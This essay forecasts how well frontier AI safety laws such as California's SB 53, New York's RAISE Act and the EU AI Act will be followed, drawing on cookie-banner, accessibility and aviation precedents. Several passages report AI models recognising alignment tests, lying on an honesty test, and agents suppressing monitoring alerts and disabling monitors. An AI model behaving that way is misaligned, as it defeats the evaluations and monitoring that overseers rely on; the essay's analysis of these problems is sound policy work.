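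SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations could miss some of the world's most capable models, because better training methods let a company reach the same capability with less computing power. Outsiders also can only estimate how much computing power a company used. The law accounts for these problems by requiring California's Department of Technology to recommend updated definitions every year, preferably ones that people outside the company can verify.

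Developers can also weaken their frameworks. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute warns that many frontier companies are quietly walking back safety commitments. Under SB 53 they may still do so, but they must publish any material change to their frameworks and a justification within 30 days.

### Compared with the older mandates

These rules should be easier to enforce than rules on websites or personal data. They cover so few developers that a regulator can check them all at no great cost. Large frontier developers can't plausibly claim that they didn't know the law or couldn't afford a lawyer, two common explanations for the failures of British public bodies. Journalists, competitors, employees and campaigners also read the developers' documents closely. The Midas Project reacted within days of a release, whereas most people who see an unlawful cookie banner just click on it.

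The strongest reason to expect developers to comply is that the government may be able to block a model's release. The June order against Anthropic worked quickly, because a company earns nothing from a model it can't sell. No state penalty puts nearly as much pressure on a developer. But the federal government has published no standard for deciding which models to block, and The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reports that officials wouldn't disclose how the framework operates. AI developers therefore can't prepare as builders do, knowing what the code requires before they apply for a permit, and nobody outside government can tell whether officials blocked a model because it was dangerous or for some other reason.

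Other features resemble the older cases that went badly. The most worrying is the duty to follow one's own document, because a company that expects a court to enforce its framework has good reason to write a vaguer one. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) quotes a typical line, "we may also solicit external expert input", which a company can't break. Under SB 53, California's attorney general can't reject a framework as too weak if it covers the listed topics and the company follows it, whereas a data protection authority can judge a company's security measures inadequate.

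Outsiders can check a company's documents more easily than its conduct. Anyone can confirm in an hour that a company has published a framework, but to learn whether its staff followed it, an investigator needs internal test results, emails and access to unreleased models. Surveys of SB 53 will therefore probably report high compliance, but they will cover only the document requirements, which are the easiest to obey.

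The penalties are also small. The maximum fine for one violation, $1 million, is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as a large developer. A company with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in $1 million every 26 minutes. If following its framework delayed a release worth $10 million a day (an invented figure), each day of delay would cost the company ten times the maximum fine. The EU could fine the same company up to $600 million. Website owners had a similar incentive to ignore the cookie banner rules, and most didn't comply. Frontier developers risk more damage to their reputations than owners of ordinary websites do, which may matter more than the fine.

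Regulators depend on the companies for knowledge. New York's new AI oversight office made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The attorney general's enforcement unit was still hiring in mid-November, six weeks before the RAISE Act takes effect (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Large developers will pay for the state's oversight through a levy, so money may be less of a problem than staffing. Experts are scarce and move between regulators and companies. *Trust but Verify* has 13 authors, one of whom has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services and another Anthropic.

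Courts or Congress could also overturn these laws. An executive order of late 2025 told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). A developer that expects SB 53 to be overturned has less reason to build an expensive compliance programme, although it would be unwise to skip the cheap parts.

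### Products that recognise a test

Every check described so far assumes that a product behaves the same way during a test as it does afterwards, which was not true of Volkswagen's diesel cars. From 2009 the company sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected official emissions tests from the steering wheel's position, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during a test and turned them down on the road, where the US Environmental Protection Agency found that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

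The official test was public and always the same, so it was easy for Volkswagen's software to recognise. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference between test and road emissions in 2014 by fitting measuring equipment to cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year. It admitted cheating in September 2015, after regulators said they wouldn't approve its 2016 diesel models without an adequate explanation. European regulators have since added road tests to their approval process.

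AI models can now recognise tests too. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. These evaluations put a model in a situation where it could deceive people or exceed its authority, and record what it does.

The 96% makes a good test result less informative, though it doesn't mean that the model misbehaves when it thinks nobody is testing it. A shop worker who suspects that a customer is a mystery shopper may serve everyone equally well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test and misbehaves in 5% of cases when it doesn't. If it is suspicious in 96% of tests, it misbehaves in 5% of the remaining 4%, so the measured rate is 0.2%. An evaluator who ran 300 tests would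 have a 55% chance (0.998^300) of seeing no misbehaviour. If the same model were suspicious in only 10% of real tasks, it would misbehave in 4.5% of them, more than 20 times the measured rate.

According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that the model's frequent suspicion makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

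A language model that notices tests is in one way a more difficult case than Volkswagen. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software on purpose, so investigators could find the instructions and prosecutors could charge the people responsible. A model can learn to notice tests in training without anyone programming it to, and its developer may be as misled as the regulator. A ban on deliberate cheating, like the American ban on "defeat devices" in cars, wouldn't cover behavior that nobody intended.

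The obvious remedy for models that recognize tests is the equivalent of a road test, in which evaluators build tests from real tasks or examine a sample of the model's actual work. But only the developer has the records of that work, and they contain customers' private data. Evaluators can also read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, which is often how they learn that it suspects a test. This method is becoming less reliable. The UK institute found that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. SB 53 doesn't mention test recognition, so a company could comply while reporting excellent results from tests its model had recognized, as long as it honestly believed the results.

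### Independent auditors

An auditor with access to a company's systems could check much of what outsiders can't, such as whether staff ran the tests promised in its framework and what the results were. Ben Snyder of Encode said in *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (StateScoop, 2026) that regulators and the public now learn about these risks largely from what companies volunteer, or from employees who sometimes sacrifice their careers. The trial of pollution auditors in Gujarat is good evidence that independent checks can change both reports and behavior.

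California nearly required outside audits of frontier developers. In July 2025 the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described amendments to SB 53 that would have required annual third-party audits of developers' compliance with their own safety protocols, starting only in 2030 to give the young auditing profession time to grow. The final law left out this requirement. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* lists audits among the provisions in earlier proposals, and Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that lawmakers weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry. The law still requires developers to describe their approach to using third parties, but a company could comply by describing a very modest approach.

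New York's legislature also passed an audit requirement but dropped it during months of negotiation over the RAISE Act, according to the NYU Stern Center. Only Illinois kept its audit requirement. Trade groups including NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, while Anthropic and OpenAI supported the bill.

The trade groups mainly objected that certified auditors, audit methods and agreed safety standards didn't exist yet. The NYU Stern Center replies that the 2028 start leaves time to develop them, and that the audit only checks whether a company follows the law and its own framework, not whether the framework is adequate. This answers most of the objection, because checking that a company ran the tests it promised requires less scientific agreement than deciding which tests are right. But the audit's narrow scope also makes it less useful, since a company with a vague framework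 could pass by complying with it.

The capacity problem may return in 2027. Illinois requires audits to follow "generally accepted" standards, and if nobody has written any by then, the industry can ask for a delay using the same argument that helped postpone the EU's high-risk rules.

Cost is the weakest objection to the Illinois audit requirement, which applies only to companies with revenue above $500 million. A hypothetical $2 million annual audit would cost such a company less than 0.4% of its revenue. An audit that delayed every release would cost far more, but the Illinois audit is annual and doesn't hold up releases.

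A more serious concern is that auditors would learn how a company protects its models and what unreleased ones can do, and a leak could help a thief or a hostile government. Illinois lets companies redact the published report. Companies can also use redaction to hide embarrassing findings, so a government official needs to see the full text and decide whether each cut was justified. SB 53 at least requires developers to describe and justify what they remove from their published documents, and to keep the original for five years.

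Under the Illinois law, the developer still chooses and pays its auditor, a flaw that the experiment in Gujarat addressed directly. Because the law covers so few developers, an audit firm that loses one client may lose a large part of its business. The state agency can already charge large developers a fee to cover the cost of running the law. If the legislature extended that power, the agency could appoint the auditors and pay them from the fee.

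New York's RAISE Act 2.0, introduced at the end of October 2026 but not enacted, would use examiners licensed by the state. It would also require companies to report quarterly on how far they have automated their own research, and let the state limit the computing power they use for training when necessary to reduce catastrophic risk. Examiners would need a clear right of access to company information as well as a licence. Snyder says the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had limited access to such information and only a few days to review it.

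## How to forecast whether an AI rule will be followed

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and the EU's duties for high-risk AI systems follow in December 2027. Anyone planning to enforce these rules has to estimate compliance before there is any data on it. The older mandates can help if the forecaster chooses comparisons honestly and makes an estimate that could be proved wrong.

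### The procedure

1. Write down the observable act that counts as compliance, precisely enough that two strangers would agree on whether it happened. Name the unit and the population too.
2. Make a separate forecast for the conduct that lawmakers wanted, since paper compliance usually runs ahead of it.
3. Choose the past cases most like the rule in five respects: the number of parties, outside checkability, whether there is a gate, whether an intermediary decides the outcome, and the enforcer's budget.
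4. Take the lowest and highest compliance rates among those cases as a starting range.
5. Adjust the range, and write down a reason for each adjustment.
6. Set a date and name the source that will settle the forecast.

The forecaster should choose comparison cases before looking up their compliance rates. Otherwise they will pick cases that fit what they already expect, such as cookie banners for a pessimist or the ICO's sweep for an optimist. Writing down the reasons also helps, because if the forecast turns out wrong, the forecaster can see which reason was mistaken.

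The table gives some candidates from the older mandates and from the voluntary promises that AI companies made.

| Case | Parties | Can outsiders check? | Pressure to comply | Share complying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accessibility of popular home pages | 1 million sites | Partly | Complaints and lawsuits | At most 4% |
| Cookie banners in 31 countries | About 170,000 banners | Yes | Regulators who seldom act | At most 15% |
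| Advertising cookies on top UK sites | 1,000 sites | Yes | Sweep, plus talks with suppliers | 42% before, 98% after |
| US federal email security | About 100 agencies | Yes | Weekly scans | 61–74% of domains at the deadline |
| New York hiring audits | Unknown | No | Two complaints in two years | 5% of 391 employers had posted one |
| Ceiling insulation as fitted, first US survey | New houses in seven states | No | Permit and inspection | 11–75%, by state |
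| AI companies' promises to the White House | 16 companies | Rarely | None in law | Average score just over 50% |

The percentages in the forecasts below are the author's estimates. Each range is meant to contain the true figure about four times in five.

### Marking AI-generated content

For images, the observable act is a tester in the EU downloading several pictures from a generator and finding a machine-readable mark in every one. The population is 50 generators chosen the way Rijsbosch and colleagues chose theirs in 2025, from search results, the app store and Hugging Face. The date is 2 August 2027, a year after the duty began. The source is a repeat of the 2025 test, which anyone can run because the researchers published their software. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) notes that the grace period for older systems ended on 2 December 2026, so the duty will cover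 every system by the test date.

Cookie banners on ordinary websites are the closest older case to the image-marking rule. Both involve many parties, anyone can test compliance, suppliers matter a great deal, and there is no check before launch. That suggests a starting range of 15% to 42% compliance. But the 2025 test measured the same products before the duty applied, so it is a better guide than any analogy. Eight of the ten companies with their own models marked every image, as did six of the other 40 systems, for a total of 28%.

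There is good reason to expect a higher figure now, because the fines are large and about 190 organisations have signed the EU's code of practice on marking. If 80–100% of the companies with their own models comply, and 25–50% of the rest, between 18 and 30 of the 50 systems would pass, so the estimate is 35–60%. The estimate is no higher because most of the small providers are outside the EU. Rijsbosch and colleagues also explain that the duty to mark falls on whoever offers the finished app, not on the company that supplies the underlying model.

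Lawmakers wanted viewers to be able to tell when a picture is artificial. Social media platforms had labelled only a third of the deepfakes in the September 2026 sample, and no new duty forces them to do more. If the sample is repeated in August 2027, the estimated share labelled is 25–50%.

Each enforcement design would raise the estimate for marking by a different route:

- **A sweep** would probably lead a third to a half of the failing providers to add marks, giving 55–80%. Half of the German website owners made their repair after a warning, but companies outside Europe are easier to lose track of and harder to punish.
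- **A gate** at the app stores would reach only the 16 phone apps among the 50 systems. If nearly all of those complied and the others behaved as forecast, the total would be 55–75%.
- **A duty on intermediaries** would make the model suppliers mark every image by default. If half to four-fifths of the 40 smaller systems then kept the mark, the total would be 55–85%. The range is wide because anyone running a copy of an open model can switch the mark off.

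Google has marked the text from its Gemini products since 2024, and Anthropic marks text from every Claude model released since 2 August 2026. To mark text, a model slightly favours words that a secret key picks out, and a detector with the same key counts how often they appear. No public tool can test either company's products, so Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday ran Google's published method on two open models (*Watermarks Without Verification*, 2026). When set to flag 1% of unmarked passages by mistake, the detector recognised 39% of marked prose passages of 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) and 56–59% of those of 400 tokens. On computer code it did little better than chance, because code leaves a model few equally good words to choose between.

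A company could therefore truthfully say that it marks all its text, and nobody outside could confirm it. Nemecek and colleagues add that companies have good reason to turn the mark off where text is very predictable, and that none discloses whether it does. They worry that marking could become "an empty compliance ritual". No percentage for text is worth publishing until the companies release detectors that report a score or give an auditor access.

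### Publishing a safety framework and following it

Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* estimates that SB 53's heaviest duties apply to five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Publication is easy to define. It means that on 1 July 2027, each company has a safety framework on its website that covers the topics the law lists.

In the nearest past case, 20 companies promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, and 12 kept that promise in 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the other eight. Six had published nothing (01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI), while IBM and Samsung had published something narrower. None of the eight is among the five companies that Brookings names. Publication is now also a legal duty, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index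 Summer 2026* found that five leading developers had published fuller frameworks as the deadlines approached. The estimate is 85–100%, which allows for one missing company.

Adherence is much harder to forecast. The measure is the share of these companies that follow their framework in every material respect throughout 2028. Illinois requires the first independent audits that year, and the audit reports should help settle the question by mid-2029. Because developers choose and pay their auditors, the forecaster should also count court findings and breaches that outsiders document.

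Past cases hardly narrow the forecast, which could be anywhere from 17% to 83%. AI companies scored 17% on their promise to protect model weights, while ten of 12 federal agencies (83%) could show that they had secured their network devices as they had reported.

Recent conduct supports a forecast in the lower half of the range. In May 2026 OpenAI published the framework that SB 53 requires and promised to assign each new model a risk tier in each of four categories, including loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the safety reports for OpenAI's next three releases included no tiers. OpenAI had assessed the two main models under an older framework, which according to the Midas Project has no category for loss of control. OpenAI says it is confident that it complies. It may have assigned the tiers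 privately, but the public was supposed to see them.

Other developers have faced similar disputes. Gallagher wrote *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* for the Midas Project, which campaigns on this issue, so the examples are the ones that look worst. xAI's framework prohibited deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a particular honesty test. A week after publishing the framework, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, and argued that the limit didn't apply to coding models.

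A new lawsuit pushes the estimate up. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack, less than four months after the company disclosed it. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and making deceptive promises about safety. He wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up profits from the practices he is challenging. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has identified. The allegations are unproven, but the profits at stake could far exceed SB 53's $1 million per violation. The attorney general's office is also monitoring the rest of the industry's compliance with state law, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California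 Attorney General's Office, 2026).

Taking all this together, the estimate is 30–60%, or between two and five companies out of eight.

A forecast has to use the text of each framework as it stands on the day of the forecast, because companies can rewrite their frameworks later. According to Gallagher, Anthropic published a less detailed document for SB 53 shortly before the law took effect and kept its detailed promises in a separate voluntary policy. In February 2026 it dropped that policy's core promise to pause development if it couldn't meet its safety thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the policy, said the old version had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities, though he doesn't believe Anthropic gave in to it. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that reviewers also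 found weakened or abandoned pause commitments at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. If every company weakened its framework, measured adherence could reach 100% without any change in how safely they work.

A sweep would raise adherence modestly, to 40–70%. State officials could compare every new safety report with the company's framework, which is how the Midas Project noticed the missing tiers, but they would catch only visible breaches. A gate that required proof of the promised tests before release could raise adherence to 60–85%. A duty on intermediaries has no obvious target, since these companies train their own models. State-appointed auditors might be the nearest substitute, but in Gujarat they improved the accuracy of pollution reports much more than the share of plants within the limit.

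### The EU's high-risk duties in December 2028

The duties for the eight areas, such as hiring and credit, start on 2 December 2027, so the forecast is for 2 December 2028 and assumes that the start date holds. Lawmakers have already moved it once, days before the deadline, and the chance that they will move it again is perhaps one in four.

A vendor complies with the documentation rule if it can hand over complete technical records within a month of a request. The compliance rate has to include vendors that wrongly decided their systems weren't high-risk. Leaving them out would overstate compliance, as would counting only the New York employers that had posted a hiring audit. Where nobody was checking, compliance with document duties was 5% for New York's hiring audits and 8% for Britain's accessibility statements. The estimate for the EU rule is higher, at 30–60%, because it binds the vendor,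 the fines are large, and banks and other big customers will probably ask for the records before they buy.

For conduct, the forecast is a 10–30% chance that a system passes an independent test of its accuracy, data and human oversight. The estimate is low because many vendors will be assessing themselves against new standards, and the first standard to arrive mainly requires documentation. The best evidence would come from a joint inspection like the one data protection authorities ran on erasure requests. If national authorities haven't published anything similar by the end of 2028, researchers could test a sample of hiring tools. If nobody does, the forecast will remain unresolved, which would be a bad sign.

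A sweep would improve documents more than conduct, because a vendor can complete its records much faster than it can rebuild a biased model. Under a gate, an outside body would have to approve each system before sale. Vendors would then produce nearly all the documents, but the body might still approve what it couldn't see, as building inspectors did with insulation.

| Author's estimates | Rule as it stands | With a sweep | With a gate | With a duty on intermediaries |
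|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image generators that mark every test image, August 2027 | 35–60% | 55–80% | 55–75% | 55–85% |
| Frontier developers with a published framework, July 2027 | 85–100% | All | All | No clear target |
| Frontier developers that follow their framework, 2028 | 30–60% | 40–70% | 60–85% | No clear target |
| High-risk vendors with complete documents, December 2028 | 30–60% | 55–80% | 85–95% | Vendors already bound |
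| High-risk systems that pass an independent test, December 2028 | 10–30% | 20–50% | 30–65% | Vendors already bound |

### A test against aviation

The four regimes behind these forecasts are a biased sample. Researchers study web accessibility and cookie consent partly because so many sites fail to comply, and a method based only on failures will predict failure. Commercial aviation is a good check on this bias.

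When the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) finds a safety defect in a type of aircraft, it issues an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect or repair the aircraft. AviationPros' *FAA Announces Results of Compliance Audits, Updates Safety Commitments* reports that inspectors found 98% compliance in more than 5,600 audits of these directives in 2008, and that airlines resolved every remaining problem before the aircraft flew again. The audits covered 117 airlines, according to Aviation Week's *FAA Oversight Scores High with ICAO*.

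This rule has few parties, a strong gate and specialist inspectors, but outsiders can't check compliance. The most similar cases in the table are federal email security and insulation in American houses. Even with generous adjustments, the procedure would probably have given a forecast of 60–95%, which would have been too pessimistic.

Part of the gap between 98% for airlines and 4% for websites comes from how the FAA counted. There were about 48 audits per airline, and if each had an independent 2% chance of finding a problem, only 38% of airlines would have passed all of them (0.98^48). Website surveys use that stricter kind of measure, since one error makes a page fail. Airlines would still look far better than websites on that measure, but the gap would be much smaller.

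The rest is real, probably largely because an airline that hasn't done the work can't fly the aircraft, and a grounded aircraft earns nothing. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directive Implementation Aviation Rulemaking Committee (AD ARC)* attributes widespread flight cancellations in March and April 2008 to compliance problems found in an audit. Airlines were presumably very careful for the rest of that audit, so the 98% figure may be higher than in an ordinary year. It also comes from a regulator describing its own system.

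But a gate works only if someone checks compliance. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1990) found significant non-compliance with the same kind of directive. Inspectors didn't always verify the work, because the FAA's guidelines left them too much discretion.

Aviation also gives mechanics instructions they can follow. A directive typically names the part, the work and the deadline, often by referring to the manufacturer's instructions. Even so, the FAA tried to make its directives clearer after the 2008 audit. FAA (2009) reviewed the clarity of one troublesome directive and the manufacturer's bulletin behind it, along with communication between the agency and the airlines.

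Frontier AI developers resemble airlines in that there are few of them and, since June 2026, they have known that the US government can keep a model off the market. This is why the estimate for adherence with a gate goes as high as 85%. But nobody has issued them the equivalent of the directives airlines receive, and no inspector has a right to enter their premises and look. The small companies behind most image generators are even less like airlines, so the failed regimes remain the better guide to whether they will follow a rule.

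### When models change faster than the rules

AI rules go out of date faster than a 2008 repair order for an aircraft part, which still makes sense several years later. Ziosi and colleagues write that lawmakers who act early may therefore lock in rules that don't work, but that waiting may leave the public exposed. The researchers expect incidents to become more frequent and more serious as models improve.

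Changes in capabilities can also make it unclear which events a forecast should count. In February 2026 Google updated the "Deep Think" mode of its Gemini 3 model. According to Gallagher, it scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Under its framework, Google promises new risk evaluations after a material improvement, but a spokesperson said the mode ran on the older model, whose evaluations still applied. Google later said it had done further safety checks. A forecaster who counted material improvements would therefore get a different total for the year than one who counted new models.

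A forecast for an AI rule should cover a year or two at most and specify in advance what happens if a company changes the product or lawmakers change the threshold. A forecast of SB 53 compliance in 2035 would mostly be a guess about whether the law still applied to the models that mattered.

### AI tools for complying and checking

AI could raise compliance by making it cheaper, especially where organizations fail to comply because they lack the skills. A small town without an accessibility specialist could ask a model to find and repair unlabelled form fields. The Department of Justice doubted in April 2026 that AI could repair content at scale, but simple fixes like this one are easier, and the tools keep improving.

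Lowering the cost of compliance does less to increase it when a company has calculated that it can ignore a rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI tool cuts the cost of complying from €10,000 to €1,000. A company facing an expected penalty of €13 would still save money by not complying.

Cheap AI may even widen the gap between what companies document and what they do, because a vendor can generate a plausible risk assessment in minutes without testing anything. That's one reason the forecast for high-risk documents is so much higher than the one for conduct. Regulators who relied on the effort of writing a document to make companies think about risk will lose that benefit.

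AI agents could help more with inspection. Mishra and colleagues' results imply that agents flagged about 120 of 250 accessibility checks. A person who reviewed only those would do about half the work and still find 67 of the 78 failures. A regulator could use agents in the same way to make sweeps cheaper, which would raise the estimates for image marking the most.

An AI inspector would be less trustworthy when inspecting another AI. According to Boone, the attorney general's lawsuit cites an October report by OpenAI that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If a model can switch off its monitor, the record could show no violations because the monitor was off. People need a way to check that the monitor was running.

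### Average rates and worst cases

A compliance rate gives every violation equal weight, which is reasonable for cookie banners. If 1% more websites comply, roughly 1% more websites respect their visitors' choices. For frontier AI, one company's failure on one day could matter more than every other company's compliance.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that eight developers each release five major models a year, and each release independently has a 95% chance of following its developer's framework. The chance that all 40 releases comply is only about 13% (0.95^40). A regulator could report average compliance of 95% and still see at least one violation in most years.

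Violations also aren't random, because someone who wants to spread a convincing fake will look for a generator that doesn't mark its images. Even a 95% marking rate might barely inconvenience that person. High marking rates are more useful against people who share fakes carelessly.

A serious event doesn't change a rule's compliance rate if the rule doesn't cover it. The Hugging Face hack, for example, fell outside SB 53's reporting rule. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, notes that the governor had vetoed a broader bill before signing the narrower one. A forecaster should therefore list the events the rule was supposed to prevent and check whether it covers them, separately from forecasting compliance.

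Aviation suggests also forecasting how long a violation will last before someone catches it. The FAA could tolerate problems in 2% of its audits because airlines fixed them before anyone flew. AI developers have no such chance if they discover a fault only after release, or if another company discovers it for them, as Hugging Face did.

A forecast for these rules should give both the average and the chance of at least one serious breach. The author estimates about a two-in-three chance that, by the end of 2027, a large frontier developer will have released a model without a safety test its framework required, and the company, an official or a court will have confirmed it.
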